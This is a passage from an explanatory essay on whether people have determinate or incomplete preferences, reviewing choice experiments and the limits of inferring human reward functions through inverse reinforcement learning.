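Within each pair of options, tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize, so only the first eleven tickets matter, and on those the two choices are identical. Savage decided that he preferred the $500,000 in both cases and said that he had corrected an error. The table gave him a reason to treat the pairs alike, if he accepted that shared prizes should not matter. But he could just as consistently have kept his second choice and given up the first. His correction may show what he came to prefer, but not that he already preferred it before he drew up the table.

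Hausman, who holds that preferences are total evaluations, replied to Infante and his co-authors in the same year. He argued that economists can correct for mistakes without believing that people have a rational agent inside them. They need only think that choices free of certain mistakes are better evidence of what is good for people. This is plainly right about some errors. Tony went to Bella Napoli because he thought Vesuvio was closed, and an economist can conclude that he would rather have gone to Vesuvio without assuming that he has a rational agent inside him.

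The reply works less well for Joe. An economist can correct Tony's false belief by looking up the opening hours, and they can both say what the mistake was. In Joe's case, somebody has to put either the cake or the fruit at the front of the counter, and neither arrangement gives him false information.

In *The Econ Within or the Econ Above?* (2023), Beck defends a form of purification that he understands through structural rationality, which requires a person's attitudes to fit together. This lets an economist say that the woman with the two bets has gone wrong somewhere, without imagining a perfect reasoner inside her. But attitudes can often fit together in more than one way, as Savage's can. Beck can therefore explain what is wrong with a set of preferences without identifying which consistent set, if any, the person already had.

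### No stored answer and no fact

When people construct an answer about what they prefer, they may be working out a preference they already had or making up a new one. Few people have memorized the answer to 17 × 24, so they have to work it out, and a confusing layout may lead them to the wrong number. But the right answer was 408 before anyone asked. By contrast, if somebody asks a novelist what the hero's sister is called and she has never thought about it, she makes up a name, and another name would have been just as good.

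Russell's untasted durian is more like the multiplication. He has no stored verdict on it, and the wording of a question might influence his guess. But his genes and taste buds may already determine whether he would love it or hate it, whoever served it and whatever they said. If so, there is a fact about his preference even though he has to construct his answer.

The poetry readings show how this could fail. Durian might give Russell a strong, strange sensation that he would call delicious if he had just paid for the fruit and revolting if somebody had paid him to eat it. Tasting it would then give him all the information he could want without settling whether he liked it. His DNA would not settle it either, unless it also determined how he would interpret the sensation.

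Someone could argue that people do have an exact price for the noise and that an anchor distorts their report of it. Asking without an anchor should then reveal the true price. Ariely and colleagues tried this with a third group, whose average price was 44 cents, close to the low-anchor group's 40 cents. But the screen had shown everyone that payments ranged from 5 cents to $1, with lower ones more common. A different range might have produced a different average, and nobody has explained which range would reveal the true price.

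The moderate position on the film test separates these cases by counting a preference as determinate only if every reasonable way of asking gives the same answer. By that standard, nearly every student preferred the keyboard to the trackball before anyone asked, because the ranking held whatever their social security numbers were. But for many of them, there was probably no fact about whether the keyboard was worth $30. The experiments can't show which students these were, because each student saw only one number, and showing them a second wouldn't have replaced the first one's influence.

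Most of these experiments also used options that were hard to choose between. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched their bets closely, and Johansson and Hall's conjuring trick would probably have failed if one photograph had shown a friend. Reversals between closely matched options do not suggest that people would reverse a preference for a contented life over a miserable one.

The careers Alice is considering may well be close in value for her. She is unlikely to have a stored answer, since nobody has asked her to weigh forty years of quiet against forty years of better pay. If her lasting interests would lead her to the same career however the counsellor put the question, she has a preference and only needs to work it out. But if she would judge every other job against the first salary he mentions, her answer will depend partly on which job he mentions first.

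## When a person prefers neither option

Russell's film test leaves out the possibility that Alice's preferences are incomplete. After watching both films, she may prefer neither life and still deny that they are equal for her.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utility functions from axioms that include completeness, the requirement that a person rank every pair of options. But they also wrote, in a passage quoted in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022), that it might even be more realistic to allow for people who can say neither which of two options they prefer nor that the two are equally desirable.

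### Three states that look alike

Alice's hesitation alone does not tell an observer whether she is indifferent, has a preference she does not know, or has no ranking of the two lives. The three states differ in how she would respond to a small improvement and to more information:

| Alice's state | Someone adds £100 to one life | She learns everything relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | She prefers the improved life | She still ranks the original lives as equal |
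| Has a preference she does not know | She may still hesitate | She finds out which life she prefers |
| Has no ranking of the two | She may still prefer neither | She may still prefer neither |

Giving someone more information does not always show whether they had a preference they didn't know about or had none. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) cites the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between "tentative" incompleteness, which comes from limited information, and "assertive" incompleteness, which comes from an unresolved conflict of values. If Alice's incompleteness is tentative, she may form a ranking once she knows more. An observer would see her hesitate, learn and decide, just as if she had discovered a preference she already had. If she learns everything and still can't decide, that is stronger evidence that she has no preference.

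### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers use the £100 test to argue that some people who prefer neither option are not indifferent. Suppose the following is true of Alice after she has watched both films:

1. She prefers neither the library life nor the mining life.
2. She prefers the mining life with an extra £100 to the same life without it.
3. She does not prefer the mining life with an extra £100 to the library life.

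If she had been indifferent between the two original lives, she would have preferred anything she ranked above one of them to the other as well, so adding £100 to one life would have made her prefer it. It did not, so she was not indifferent. Since she also preferred neither life, her preferences are incomplete. Savage used the same test in *The Foundations of Statistics*, where he suggested that a tiny bonus would decide the choice of anyone who was indifferent.

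One objection to the small-improvement argument is that someone who is indifferent between two options can stay indifferent when one of them is slightly improved. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) describes someone who wants a tasteful flat and compares a long series of flats, each with very slightly better fixtures than the one before. Replacing one ornate golden door handle never turns a tacky flat into a tasteful one, so she is indifferent between each flat and the next. Yet she prefers the last flat to the first. Her preferences therefore violate the argument's assumption that indifference is transitive.

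The argument can avoid cases like the door handles by using only improvements that the person would care about in isolation. Alice, for example, would always choose the mining life with £100 over the same life without it. Someone could still object that she overlooks the £100 when the lives also differ in danger, company and noise, but the experimenter can then raise the sum. If she is just as undecided with £1,000, it's no longer plausible that she ranked the lives equally and overlooked the money.

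A more serious objection is that Alice may not know what she prefers. Suppose the library life is worth £3,000 more to her than the mining life, but she can judge the difference only to within £5,000. She will hesitate between them, and she will still hesitate after someone adds £100 to the mining life. She will say that she prefers neither, but she will be wrong. Her hesitation shows only that she hasn't worked out which life she prefers.

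The philosopher Ruth Chang answers with a case in which it's hard to believe that the person has a preference she doesn't know about. A woman has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant jasmine tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. Both tastes are fresh in her memory, and nobody is better placed to say which she likes more. If she still has a preference between them, it's unclear what it could consist in.

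This reply is weaker for careers. Before Alice watches the films, she knows so little about both lives that her hesitation proves almost nothing. After the films, anyone who thinks she has an unknown preference for the library has to explain what undetected fact about her makes her prefer it. Genes and taste buds could fix a preference about durian, but it is much less clear what would fix an exact exchange rate between quiet and pay. There would have to be a precise sum, perhaps £3,000, at which her preference switched to the mine, even though neither she nor anyone who knew her could find it. Such a sum could exist, but her hesitation is no reason to believe it does. The argument therefore shows that indifference is a poor explanation of Alice's hesitation, but it does not prove that her preferences are incomplete.

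### Incomparable, on a par or vague

Philosophers who accept the small-improvement argument disagree about how the two options are related. Most write about which option is better rather than which one a person prefers, but their accounts also apply to preferences.

Joseph Raz defends the simplest view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good, and there is nothing more to say about how they compare. One of his examples is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. A person may have reasons to reject bad options but no decisive reason to choose one of these careers over the other, so they can sensibly take either. On this view, "Alice prefers the library", "Alice prefers the mine" and "Alice is indifferent" are all false.

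Chang thinks that such options are comparable. In her view, one thing can be better than, worse than or equal to another, or the two can be "on a par". Her argument, adapted to Alice, starts with a dreadful mining life that is plainly worse than the library life. We then improve it in tiny steps until it becomes the mining life in the film. Chang holds that one tiny improvement cannot turn two lives that Alice can compare into two that she cannot. If so, the final pair is comparable too. Since neither life is better and they are not equal, they must be on a par.

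The reasoning resembles the famous bad argument that a single grain of sand is a heap, because removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Chang thinks the resemblance is misleading, but her critics don't. The dispute would be hard to settle by watching Alice, because £100 won't sway her and £50,000 probably will, whether the lives are incomparable or on a par.

John Broome argues that the whole phenomenon is vagueness, like the vagueness of "heap". He compares a career in the church with a series of careers in the army, ranging from terrible to superb. The church is better than the terrible ones and worse than the superb ones. For the army careers in between, Broome thinks it is neither true nor false that the army is better, just as it is neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

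Broome also argues that these cases leave no room for incomparability as Raz understands it. Suppose a range of army careers were definitely neither better nor worse than the church. The edge of this range would be blurred, so for some slightly better army career, it would be false that the church is better but unclear whether the army is. Broome thinks this imbalance is enough to make the army better, which contradicts the assumption that this was unclear. Critics such as Erik Carlson reject this step. A patch of colour that is definitely not yellow and only doubtfully red need not be red, though Broome could reply that his principle is about comparisons.

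On Broome's view, the first premise of the small-improvement argument is not strictly true of Alice, because the claim that she prefers the library is indefinite rather than false. According to one common theory of vagueness, it is even true that she prefers one life, prefers the other, or ranks them equally, because this would hold wherever we drew the line between preferring and not preferring. But there would still be no fact about which of the three is true, so a machine could not find out.

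Martin Peterson calls a preference determinate only if the person knows about it and is disposed to act on it. This is stricter than requiring that there be a fact about what the person prefers. He defines indeterminate preferences by the probabilities that people assign to their own choices. If Alice thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she would choose the library life over the mining life, her preference is indeterminate and leans towards the library.

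This fits the £100 test well. An indifferent person might give 50 percent at first and would then be certain to take whichever life came with the money. Alice might move only from 60 percent to 58. But Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi have argued that people can't assign probabilities to actions while they are deciding between them. If Alice named odds on choosing the library and somebody offered her a bet at those odds, she could win just by choosing the library, so the odds would not measure what she expected. The definition also doesn't explain her uncertainty. She might say 60 percent because she has no ranking, or because she has one and is guessing what it is.

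### A person with several utility functions

The mathematician and economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that much of expected utility theory survives without completeness. If a person's preferences satisfy the other axioms, there is a utility function that gives one option a higher expected value than another whenever she prefers it. But the function also assigns numbers to options she has not ranked against each other, so we can't infer from an option's higher number that she prefers it.

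Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 with a set of utility functions. A person prefers A to B if every function in her set gives A at least as high an expected utility as B, and at least one function gives A a higher expected utility. She is indifferent if every function gives both options the same expected utility. If some functions rank A higher and others rank B higher, she neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them.

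Suppose Alice has two utility functions, one favouring quiet and the other adventure. As in her original choice, a librarian's life has a 0.5 chance of being absorbing, and the mine has a 0.6 chance of staying open.

| | Quiet function | Adventure function |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbing library life | 10 | 8 |
| Dull library life | 2 | 2 |
| Mine stays open | 8 | 10 |
| Mine closes | 0 | 0 |
| Value of "librarian" | 6 | 5 |
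| Value of "coal miner" | 4.8 | 6 |

The functions rank the careers differently, so Alice prefers neither. If £100 adds 0.1 to the value of any life on both functions, a £100 bonus for miners raises the mining career's value to 4.9 and 6.1, and the rankings still differ. The bonus has to reach £1,200 before the quiet function stops ranking the library higher. The model reproduces the small-improvement argument and shows how large an improvement would give Alice a preference.

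Now suppose the chance that the mine stays open falls to 0.4. The mine is then worth 3.2 on one function and 4 on the other, so both favour the library. Alice prefers being a librarian to being a miner, although she still does not rank the two best lives. Russell expects her to be unsure about the careers and definite about the lives, but the example shows that the reverse is also possible.

### An imprecise mind or an imprecise model

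A set of utility functions can mean two different things, though the mathematics is the same in both cases. One of the functions may be Alice's, and the modeller doesn't know which. She then has complete preferences, and better evidence would eventually narrow the set to one. Or the whole set may describe her preferences, and no single function does. More evidence would then show the modeller more exactly which pairs of options she doesn't rank, but it would not remove those gaps.

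Thoma argues that the imprecision is often in the person. Her example is someone choosing between a small flat close to nature and a medium-sized one with a short commute. The building with the short commute also has many larger flats, and the largest is clearly better than the small flat near nature. Expected utility theory implies an exact size at which the flats in that building become preferable. Thoma thinks a person's desires for space, nature and a short commute may not determine that size, even if each desire is perfectly precise, because nothing in the person fixes how much one desire counts against another.

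Many economists think people should have complete and consistent preferences, because otherwise they can end up with a sure loss. Suppose Alice has accepted the mining job with a £100 bonus. She has no preference between that and the library, so she agrees to swap it for the library. She also has no preference between the library and the mining job without a bonus, so she agrees to swap again. She is now £100 worse off, although she never chose an option she ranked lower than the one she gave up. She could avoid this by remembering the bonus and refusing the last swap, but a complete ranking would protect her even if she forgot it.

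Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that rationality requires complete preferences. She calls it the "precision fallacy" to infer from this that a person's interests are already precise enough to measure. If Alice ought to decide how much quiet matters relative to pay, it doesn't follow that there is one way she ought to decide it. Until she does, there may be no fact about which career serves her interests better. If she decides arbitrarily, just to stop going back and forth, her choices will become consistent but her desires will stay as imprecise as before. An observer could then mistake her policy for a preference she had all along.

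Thoma relies on examples that most readers will recognize, not on psychological measurements. Her hypothesis about attitudes to risk is that often no psychological fact settles which consistent attitude a person really has. Someone who believes in hidden rankings can accept all her examples and say that the people in them don't know their own exchange rates, but that is also a psychological claim and needs evidence.

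### Ticking several options

Experimenters have mostly tried to distinguish indecision from indifference, which is easier than distinguishing missing preferences from unknown ones. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, measured indifference by letting people choose more than one option. The 138 participants saw 50 menus, each with two to four pairs of gift cards, and ticked as many pairs as they liked. The experimenter then drew one menu for each participant. Those who had ticked every pair on it received one at random. The others made a final choice, and lost half of a £2.40 payment if they took a pair they had not ticked.

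These rules give people a reason to tick everything only if they don't mind what they get. On menus with two pairs, people ticked both about 16 percent of the time. The choices of 100 participants came reasonably close to maximizing a utility function, in that Gerasimou had to discard at most 15 of each person's 50 choices to make the rest fit. For 83 of them, the best-fitting function included at least one case of indifference.

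The analysis assumes that these people had complete preferences. Someone who couldn't rank a bookshop card against a restaurant card might also tick both and let chance decide, and the analysis would then count them as indifferent. The experiment therefore doesn't separate indifference from incompleteness. Adding £1 to one of the pairs would have helped, since only indifferent people would then be sure to take the pair with the extra money. The experiment also can't separate a missing preference from an unknown one.

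### Paying to put off a choice

Costa-Gomes and colleagues let people postpone their decisions. Students in St Andrews chose from every possible menu of two to five headsets, which had similar prices but different strengths. One group had to choose each time, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". The researchers later drew one menu for each student and asked for a final choice. One student in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had put off the choice paid 50 pence or £1 for the delay, and those who changed an earlier choice paid several pounds.

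About 35 percent of the students who could postpone did so at least once. Among all the students who could postpone, 71 percent made fully consistent choices, compared with 57 percent of those who had to choose every time. We would expect this difference if forcing people to choose between options they can't rank makes their choices erratic. But people who make fewer choices also have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When the researchers subtracted the share of people who would have been consistent by choosing at random from the same menus, the first figure fell to 61 percent and the second stayed at 57.

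A comparison of students who scored high and low on a questionnaire about indecisiveness gives better support. Among high scorers, 78 percent were consistent when they could postpone the choice, but only 47 percent were when they could not. Among low scorers, the option to postpone made almost no difference.

The experiment gives some evidence about whether students who postponed their choice lacked a preference or just didn't know it. In one version, students could try out the headsets before the final choice, so paying to wait could help them find out which one they liked. Students in the other version learned nothing new but postponed about as often, so a wish for more information can't be the whole explanation. They may still have hoped to work out their preference by thinking about it, and some people postpone for other reasons. In the first version, 58 students paid to postpone even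 when the menu contained only one headset, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that postponing a choice is not enough to identify incomplete preferences.

They also describe an experiment by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer that comes close to the small-improvement argument. People could choose a lottery or a sum of cash immediately and get a small bonus, or wait a week to choose and forgo the bonus. Someone indifferent between the two would choose immediately. Someone who waited was probably not indifferent, but may have had no preference or may have expected to discover one during the week.

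### Leaving questions unanswered

Nielsen and Rigotti let 639 people online say when they could not rank two gambles. Each gamble's payoff depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise, and another paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise. In each of 50 comparisons, people could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same or answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2".

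To encourage honest answers, the researchers told people that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their rankings and then choose a gamble for them. The algorithm would ignore any comparison marked "I don't know", so people had a reason to give that answer whenever a guess might mislead it.

Of the participants, 39 percent answered "I don't know" at least once, but only in about 3 percent of comparisons. They distinguished this answer from indifference. When both gambles were identical, 93 percent ranked them equally and fewer than 1 percent said they didn't know. They tended to report indifference between similar gambles and "I don't know" between very different ones, which fits the idea that trade-offs are hard when options differ a lot in several respects.

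To test whether people were unsure about the chance of a verb rather than about their tastes, Nielsen and Rigotti told other participants the exact probability. Of these participants, 37 percent still used the answer at least once, so uncertainty about the world was not the main cause. The remaining uncertainty was about how much risk to accept for a larger prize.

The same participants also made the comparisons without the option of saying "I don't know". In 14 percent of the cases where they had stated a clear preference, they chose the other gamble. These reversals were most common in the comparisons that other people had marked "I don't know", with correlations of about 0.8. If every reversal counts as a gap in someone's preferences, 98 percent of people had at least one. That figure is probably too high, because people also reverse their answers when they are careless or have changed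 their minds.

This experiment separates indecision from indifference better than the previous ones, but it does not separate people who have no preference from people who don't know their preference. When the researchers asked people why they had given the answer, 75 percent chose the explanation that they didn't know which gamble they preferred, which could be true of either group. In another version, the researchers hid some of the prizes. When the two gambles differed only in the hidden prizes, 36 percent said they didn't know how they ranked them. These people preferred the larger prize but didn't know which it was, so people also give this answer when they lack information.

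### Choices that no complete ranking explains

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, looked for choices that nobody with complete preferences would make, instead of asking people whether they had a preference. They showed 218 students in Toronto pairs of shapes and let them bet on which was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. Everyone wanted the money, so any indecision had to come from what they believed about the shapes.

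For each shape, students compared a bet on it with lotteries that had a known chance of winning the same prize. They could name either a single point at which they would switch from the bet to the lottery or a range. Within the range, a coin toss decided whether they got the bet or the lottery. They also chose directly between the two bets, and could leave that choice to chance too.

Someone who leaves a choice to chance may still have a preference. A person who dislikes unknown odds may toss a coin between the two bets as a hedge, since this gives her a 50 percent chance of winning, whichever shape is larger. The researchers therefore worked out which choices even a person who likes to hedge could not consistently make.

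Suppose a student gives the range from 45 to 55 percent for both shapes. At the top of the range, she chooses a coin toss between a bet on the left shape and a 55 percent lottery over the 55 percent lottery for certain. If her preferences are complete, the coin toss must be at least as good for her as the lottery. The same is true for the right shape. People who like to hedge do not mind mixing two options that are both good enough, so an even mixture of these two coin tosses must also be at least as good as the 55 percent lottery. But half the time this mixture gives her a bet on a random shape, which wins with probability 50 percent, and the other half it gives her the 55 percent lottery, so her total chance of winning is 52.5 percent. She would have to consider a 52.5 percent chance of the prize at least as good as a 55 percent chance, which makes no sense.

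If her preferences are incomplete, there is no contradiction, because her choice of the coin toss shows only that she did not prefer the lottery to it.

Students gave at least one range in 41 percent of rounds. In 43 percent of those rounds, or about one sixth of all rounds, no complete preferences of this general kind could explain their answers. Nearly three quarters of the students gave such answers at least once, including most of those who had done well on a quiz about the rules. When students left the choice between the two bets to chance, indifference could explain about 32 percent of cases and hedging another 38 percent. Neither could explain the remaining 30 percent.

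Indecision also depended on the kind of comparison. One pair of squares and one pair of rectangles had almost the same areas, and students identified the larger shape about equally often in both. But they gave answers that indicated indifference in 50 percent of rounds with the squares and 18 percent with the rectangles, and they gave ranges much more often with the rectangles. A person can compare squares by the length of one side, but to compare rectangles she has to combine two lengths. Weighing quiet against pay is harder in a similar way, because Alice has to combine things she can judge quite well separately.

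This is the best evidence so far that some choices do not come from a complete ranking, but it does not fully separate a missing preference from an unknown one. A student who had a complete ranking but could not consult it might also give a range and let a coin decide. The results therefore rule out a complete ranking that guides her answers, but not one that has no influence on them. A ranking with no influence is hard to take seriously if preferences are dispositions to choose. Another limitation is that the experiment is about beliefs. One shape was larger, and the students could have found out which by using a ruler, but Alice may know all the facts about both lives and still have no ranking.

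## What can be inferred about preferences from behaviour

Most of the evidence so far came from people answering questions or making choices that a researcher had set up. Inverse reinforcement learning lets a machine learn from what people do anyway. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each thing that happens, and the machine looks for behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse method starts with someone's observed behaviour, and the machine looks for the reward function that would explain that behaviour.

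### From a seat on a plane to a reward function

Russell uses the choice between an aisle seat and a window seat as an example. Suppose a machine books flights for Harriet and has to work out which seat she prefers. Its model of her has five parts:

- the states she can be in, such as choosing a seat or sitting by the window
- the actions open to her in each state
- the probability that each action will lead to each possible next state
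- a reward function, which gives a number to each step
- an assumption about how she turns rewards into actions

The machine takes everything on this list as known except the reward function. It starts with several candidates and a probability for each. For every candidate, it calculates how likely Harriet would be to act as she did if those were her rewards. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate's probability by that likelihood and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

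Suppose the machine starts with two equally probable candidates for Harriet's preferences. In one, a window seat is worth 1 more to her than an aisle seat, and in the other it is worth 1 less. The machine assumes that she chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, under which she takes the seat she prefers 73 percent of the time. After she books one window seat, the probability that she prefers windows is 73 percent. After three in a row it is 95 percent, and if she then books an aisle seat it falls to 88 percent.

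These figures depend on the rest of the model. If only window seats were left on those three flights, both candidates predict her bookings equally well, so the machine should learn nothing from them. If it doesn't know that the aisle seats were taken, it will become confident, without good evidence, that she prefers window seats.

Rewards can also come long after the action. Harriet may book an aisle seat on a night flight because she expects to get up at three in the morning and would hate to climb over a sleeping stranger. So for each candidate reward function, the machine has to solve Harriet's planning problem, adding up all the rewards that would follow from an action and usually giving less weight to later ones.

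### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Even if Harriet never makes a mistake, many reward functions fit what she does. The simplest gives 0 to everything, which makes all behaviour equally good. Doubling every reward also leaves the best course of action unchanged, but this is harmless because the doubled rewards rank everything in the same order.

Potential shaping is a less obvious case. Suppose a machine gives Alice 3 points when she enters library school and takes them away when she leaves. Every life that includes the school has the same total as before, so the best plan is the same. (If later rewards count for less, the two numbers have to differ slightly.) Her behaviour therefore can't show whether she enjoys starting the course and dislikes finishing it, or feels nothing at either moment.

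Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions are consistent with various kinds of evidence, assuming unlimited data. They also asked when it matters that more than one reward function fits. If they all lead to the same later decision, the machine can use any of them.

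One of their results bears on Russell's claim about whole lives. Suppose a machine had complete data on Alice's preferences among lotteries over whole lives, and her rewards for each life added up. It still couldn't distinguish her reward function from one altered by potential shaping that treats every starting point alike, by multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or by changing the rewards for events that can never happen, because none of these changes affects her preferences among the lotteries. The remaining ambiguity is about how to divide the value of a life among its moments, and someone who thinks whole lives are the proper objects of preference can ignore it.

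Another kind of ambiguity is more serious. In the original example, the mine had a 60 percent chance of staying open. A pair of rewards very different from Alice's gives the mining career the same average:

| | Alice's rewards | Wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Mine stays open | 8 | 0 |
| Mine closes | 0 | 12 |
| Value of "coal miner" if the chance of staying open is 60% | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Value of "coal miner" if the chance of staying open is 90% | 7.2 | 1.2 |

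The library is worth 6, so when the chance is 60 percent, Alice would choose it under either set of rewards, and watching her do so a thousand times would not show which set is right. If the mine then wins a contract that raises the chance to 90 percent, she would do better to switch, but a machine with the wrong rewards would advise her to stay at the library.

Skalse and his colleagues proved a general version of this. If the odds of the outcomes have changed since the machine collected its evidence, then for any values we assign to the options under the new odds, some reward function produces those values and still fits all the old behaviour perfectly. So a machine that has learned from most kinds of behaviour can safely advise Alice in the circumstances where it watched her, but its advice isn't guaranteed to be good once those circumstances change. The remedy is to observe people under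 several sets of odds, which also helped to separate Alice from Beth. Combining sources of evidence helps too, provided that each rules out something the other leaves open.

### Behaviour that includes mistakes

People make mistakes. A machine that assumed Lee Sedol played perfectly would have to conclude from his losing moves that he wanted to lose. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for errors, but only random ones, which become rarer the worse they are. Many human errors are systematic. Somebody who smokes every day and wishes she didn't makes the same mistake each time, and after a few hundred cigarettes a machine that allows only for random errors will infer with near certainty that she prefers smoking.

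The machine therefore needs to learn both what a person's rewards are and how the person gets from those rewards to actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this link a planner, which takes in a reward function and produces a complete rule for acting. The planner contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. The machine observes only the person's actions, so it has to infer both the planner and the reward function from them.

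Their first theorem is that behaviour places no limit on the reward function. For any behaviour and any rewards, some planner produces that behaviour from those rewards. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the rewards and always produces the observed behaviour will do. Here are five explanations of how Lee Sedol plays, all of which predict exactly the same moves:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
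|---|---|
| To win | He searches ahead very well, but not perfectly |
| To lose | He picks the moves that someone with the same limited foresight would pick in order to win |
| To make precisely the moves he makes | Perfectly |
| To avoid precisely the moves he makes | He does the worst he can every time |
| Nothing | He makes these moves regardless |

Watching more games would not help, since all five make the same predictions about every game he could play. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it has no further behaviour to learn from. Whatever the machine then does on the person's behalf, there is a reward function by which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

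### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, one might expect "he wants to win and searches ahead" to be simpler than an endless list of moves he wants to make.

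Preferring shorter explanations doesn't rule out the absurd ones, because they can be built from the sensible one with little added length. Suppose the sensible explanation is a program of 10,000 characters. Running it produces all of Lee's moves, so the moves can be described in only slightly more than 10,000 characters. A few more lines turn this description into "he wants to make precisely these moves" or "he wants nothing and makes them anyway". No explanation that fits the moves can be much shorter than these, since it could also be used to generate the moves.

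The explanation that he wants to lose only requires adding two minus signs, one in front of the rewards and one in the planner. They cancel out, and the program is hardly any longer.

So far, this shows only that the absurd explanations are nearly as short as the shortest one, which might not be enough. On the usual way of turning length into probability, each extra binary digit halves an explanation's probability, so one that is 20 digits longer starts out about a million times less probable. If the sensible explanation were the shortest, a machine might still consider it far more probable than most of its rivals. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the sensible explanation to be considerably longer than the absurd ones, which they conjecture but do not prove.

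They have several reasons for it. A sensible account of someone's errors has to specify how large each bias is, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what she will pay for chocolates and how far for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais puzzle that had troubled Savage. Their subjects disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account that labels one answer a mistake has to specify whose standards it uses, and the behaviour doesn't supply that information. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for separating preferences from errors and haven't found one.

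This last reason is weak, because a simple rule may be hard to find. The point about disagreement is stronger, but it shows only that the machine would need more information to match particular people's judgments, and this information might be short. The conjecture is plausible, but much of the argument depends on it. The part about the explanation with two minus signs does not, because that explanation is about as simple as the sensible one either way.

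The argument also depends on the language the programs are written in, because one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann set such languages aside as unreasonable, though there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable one.

### Building in assumptions about error

Engineers can avoid the theorem's conclusion by ruling out most planners. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a learner that allows for only a few kinds of error: people may have false beliefs, make random slips and give in to temptation.

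The model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly at first and more slowly as the delay grows. In a simple version, something worth 10 that is *d* steps away feels worth 10/(1 + *d*). For example, someone is walking to a vegetarian café, which she values at 10, along a road that passes a doughnut shop, which she values at 6. At the start, the shop is three steps away and feels worth 6/4 = 1.5, while the café is five steps away and feels worth 10/6, or about 1.7, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the shop, the doughnut feels worth 6 and the café, still two steps away, feels worth about 3.3, so she goes in.

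Evans and colleagues distinguish a naive walker, who doesn't foresee being tempted by the doughnut shop, from a sophisticated one, who takes a longer road to avoid it. A machine that allowed only for random slips would have trouble explaining either walk, because both walkers took a strange route to what they ate, a doughnut for the naive walker and a salad for the sophisticated one. Evans and colleagues' learner calculates the probability of every combination of tastes, beliefs and weaknesses, but it often can't settle on one from a single walk. For instance, if a noodle shop on the longer road was closed, the second walker may have gone that way hoping for noodles.

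Evans and colleagues compared their learner's inferences with people's. When 71 people wrote their own explanations of a walk, their three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the learner scored highest. In another test, 50 people saw someone go to a doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the longer road. The learner gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, and 54 percent of the people agreed. A learner that ignores temptation would infer that the person prefers doughnuts.

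That figure has a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the true split could easily be even. It does show that many people don't simply count visits. But the learner could agree with people and still be wrong about the walker, which was a drawing on a grid. If the learner and its judges share a mistaken idea of temptation, the test will not reveal it.

The learner also avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations because its designers left them out. One number in the model sets how reliably a person picks what is best for her, from 0 for random choice to infinity for perfect choice. Describing someone who reliably picks what is worst for her would require a negative number. Excluding negative numbers is sensible, but nothing in the walkers' behaviour justifies it.

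### What people say and how they work inside

We could also ask people what they want. Lee Sedol would have said that he was trying to win. In *Human Compatible*, Russell treats speech as rich evidence, following the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how people convey more than their words literally mean. In Russell's example, Harriet stops at a petrol station in the desert and sends a robot to fetch coffee. The station has none, and the nearest cup is two hundred miles away. Her request shows that she likes coffee and thought there was some nearby at a fair price, though she might have been just as happy with tea. The robot should therefore come back and tell her instead of going to get the coffee.

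The theorem also applies to speech, because speech is behaviour. A complete description of Lee's behaviour includes what he says in interviews. A man who wanted to lose and always did the opposite of what would help him might well announce that he wanted to win. To use speech as evidence, a machine has to assume that people mostly try to tell the truth about what they want and mostly succeed. Given that assumption, a machine can learn more from one sentence than from a year of watching. But the experiments with switched photographs and altered election forms show that people sometimes explain choices they never made, so the assumption needs qualifications too.

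Evidence about how a person reaches decisions might help more. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent is playing with great confidence, as if he held that pair, but she stays in. She may want his money and think she is likely to win, given the cards. Or she may be attracted to him, hope to flatter him by losing, and think she is likely to lose, given how he is playing. Anyone who could see the steps of her reasoning could tell which motive she had.

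This works only if the observer can tell which part of her reasoning represents the cards and which represents the man. That is easy in a program with helpfully named parts, but in a brain the observer would have to work it out. As Petersen noted about machines, the same activity can mean different things depending on what it is connected to.

### Assumptions that are value judgments

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They argue that people must already share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants and when she is being foolish, and they could not have learned this from observation alone.

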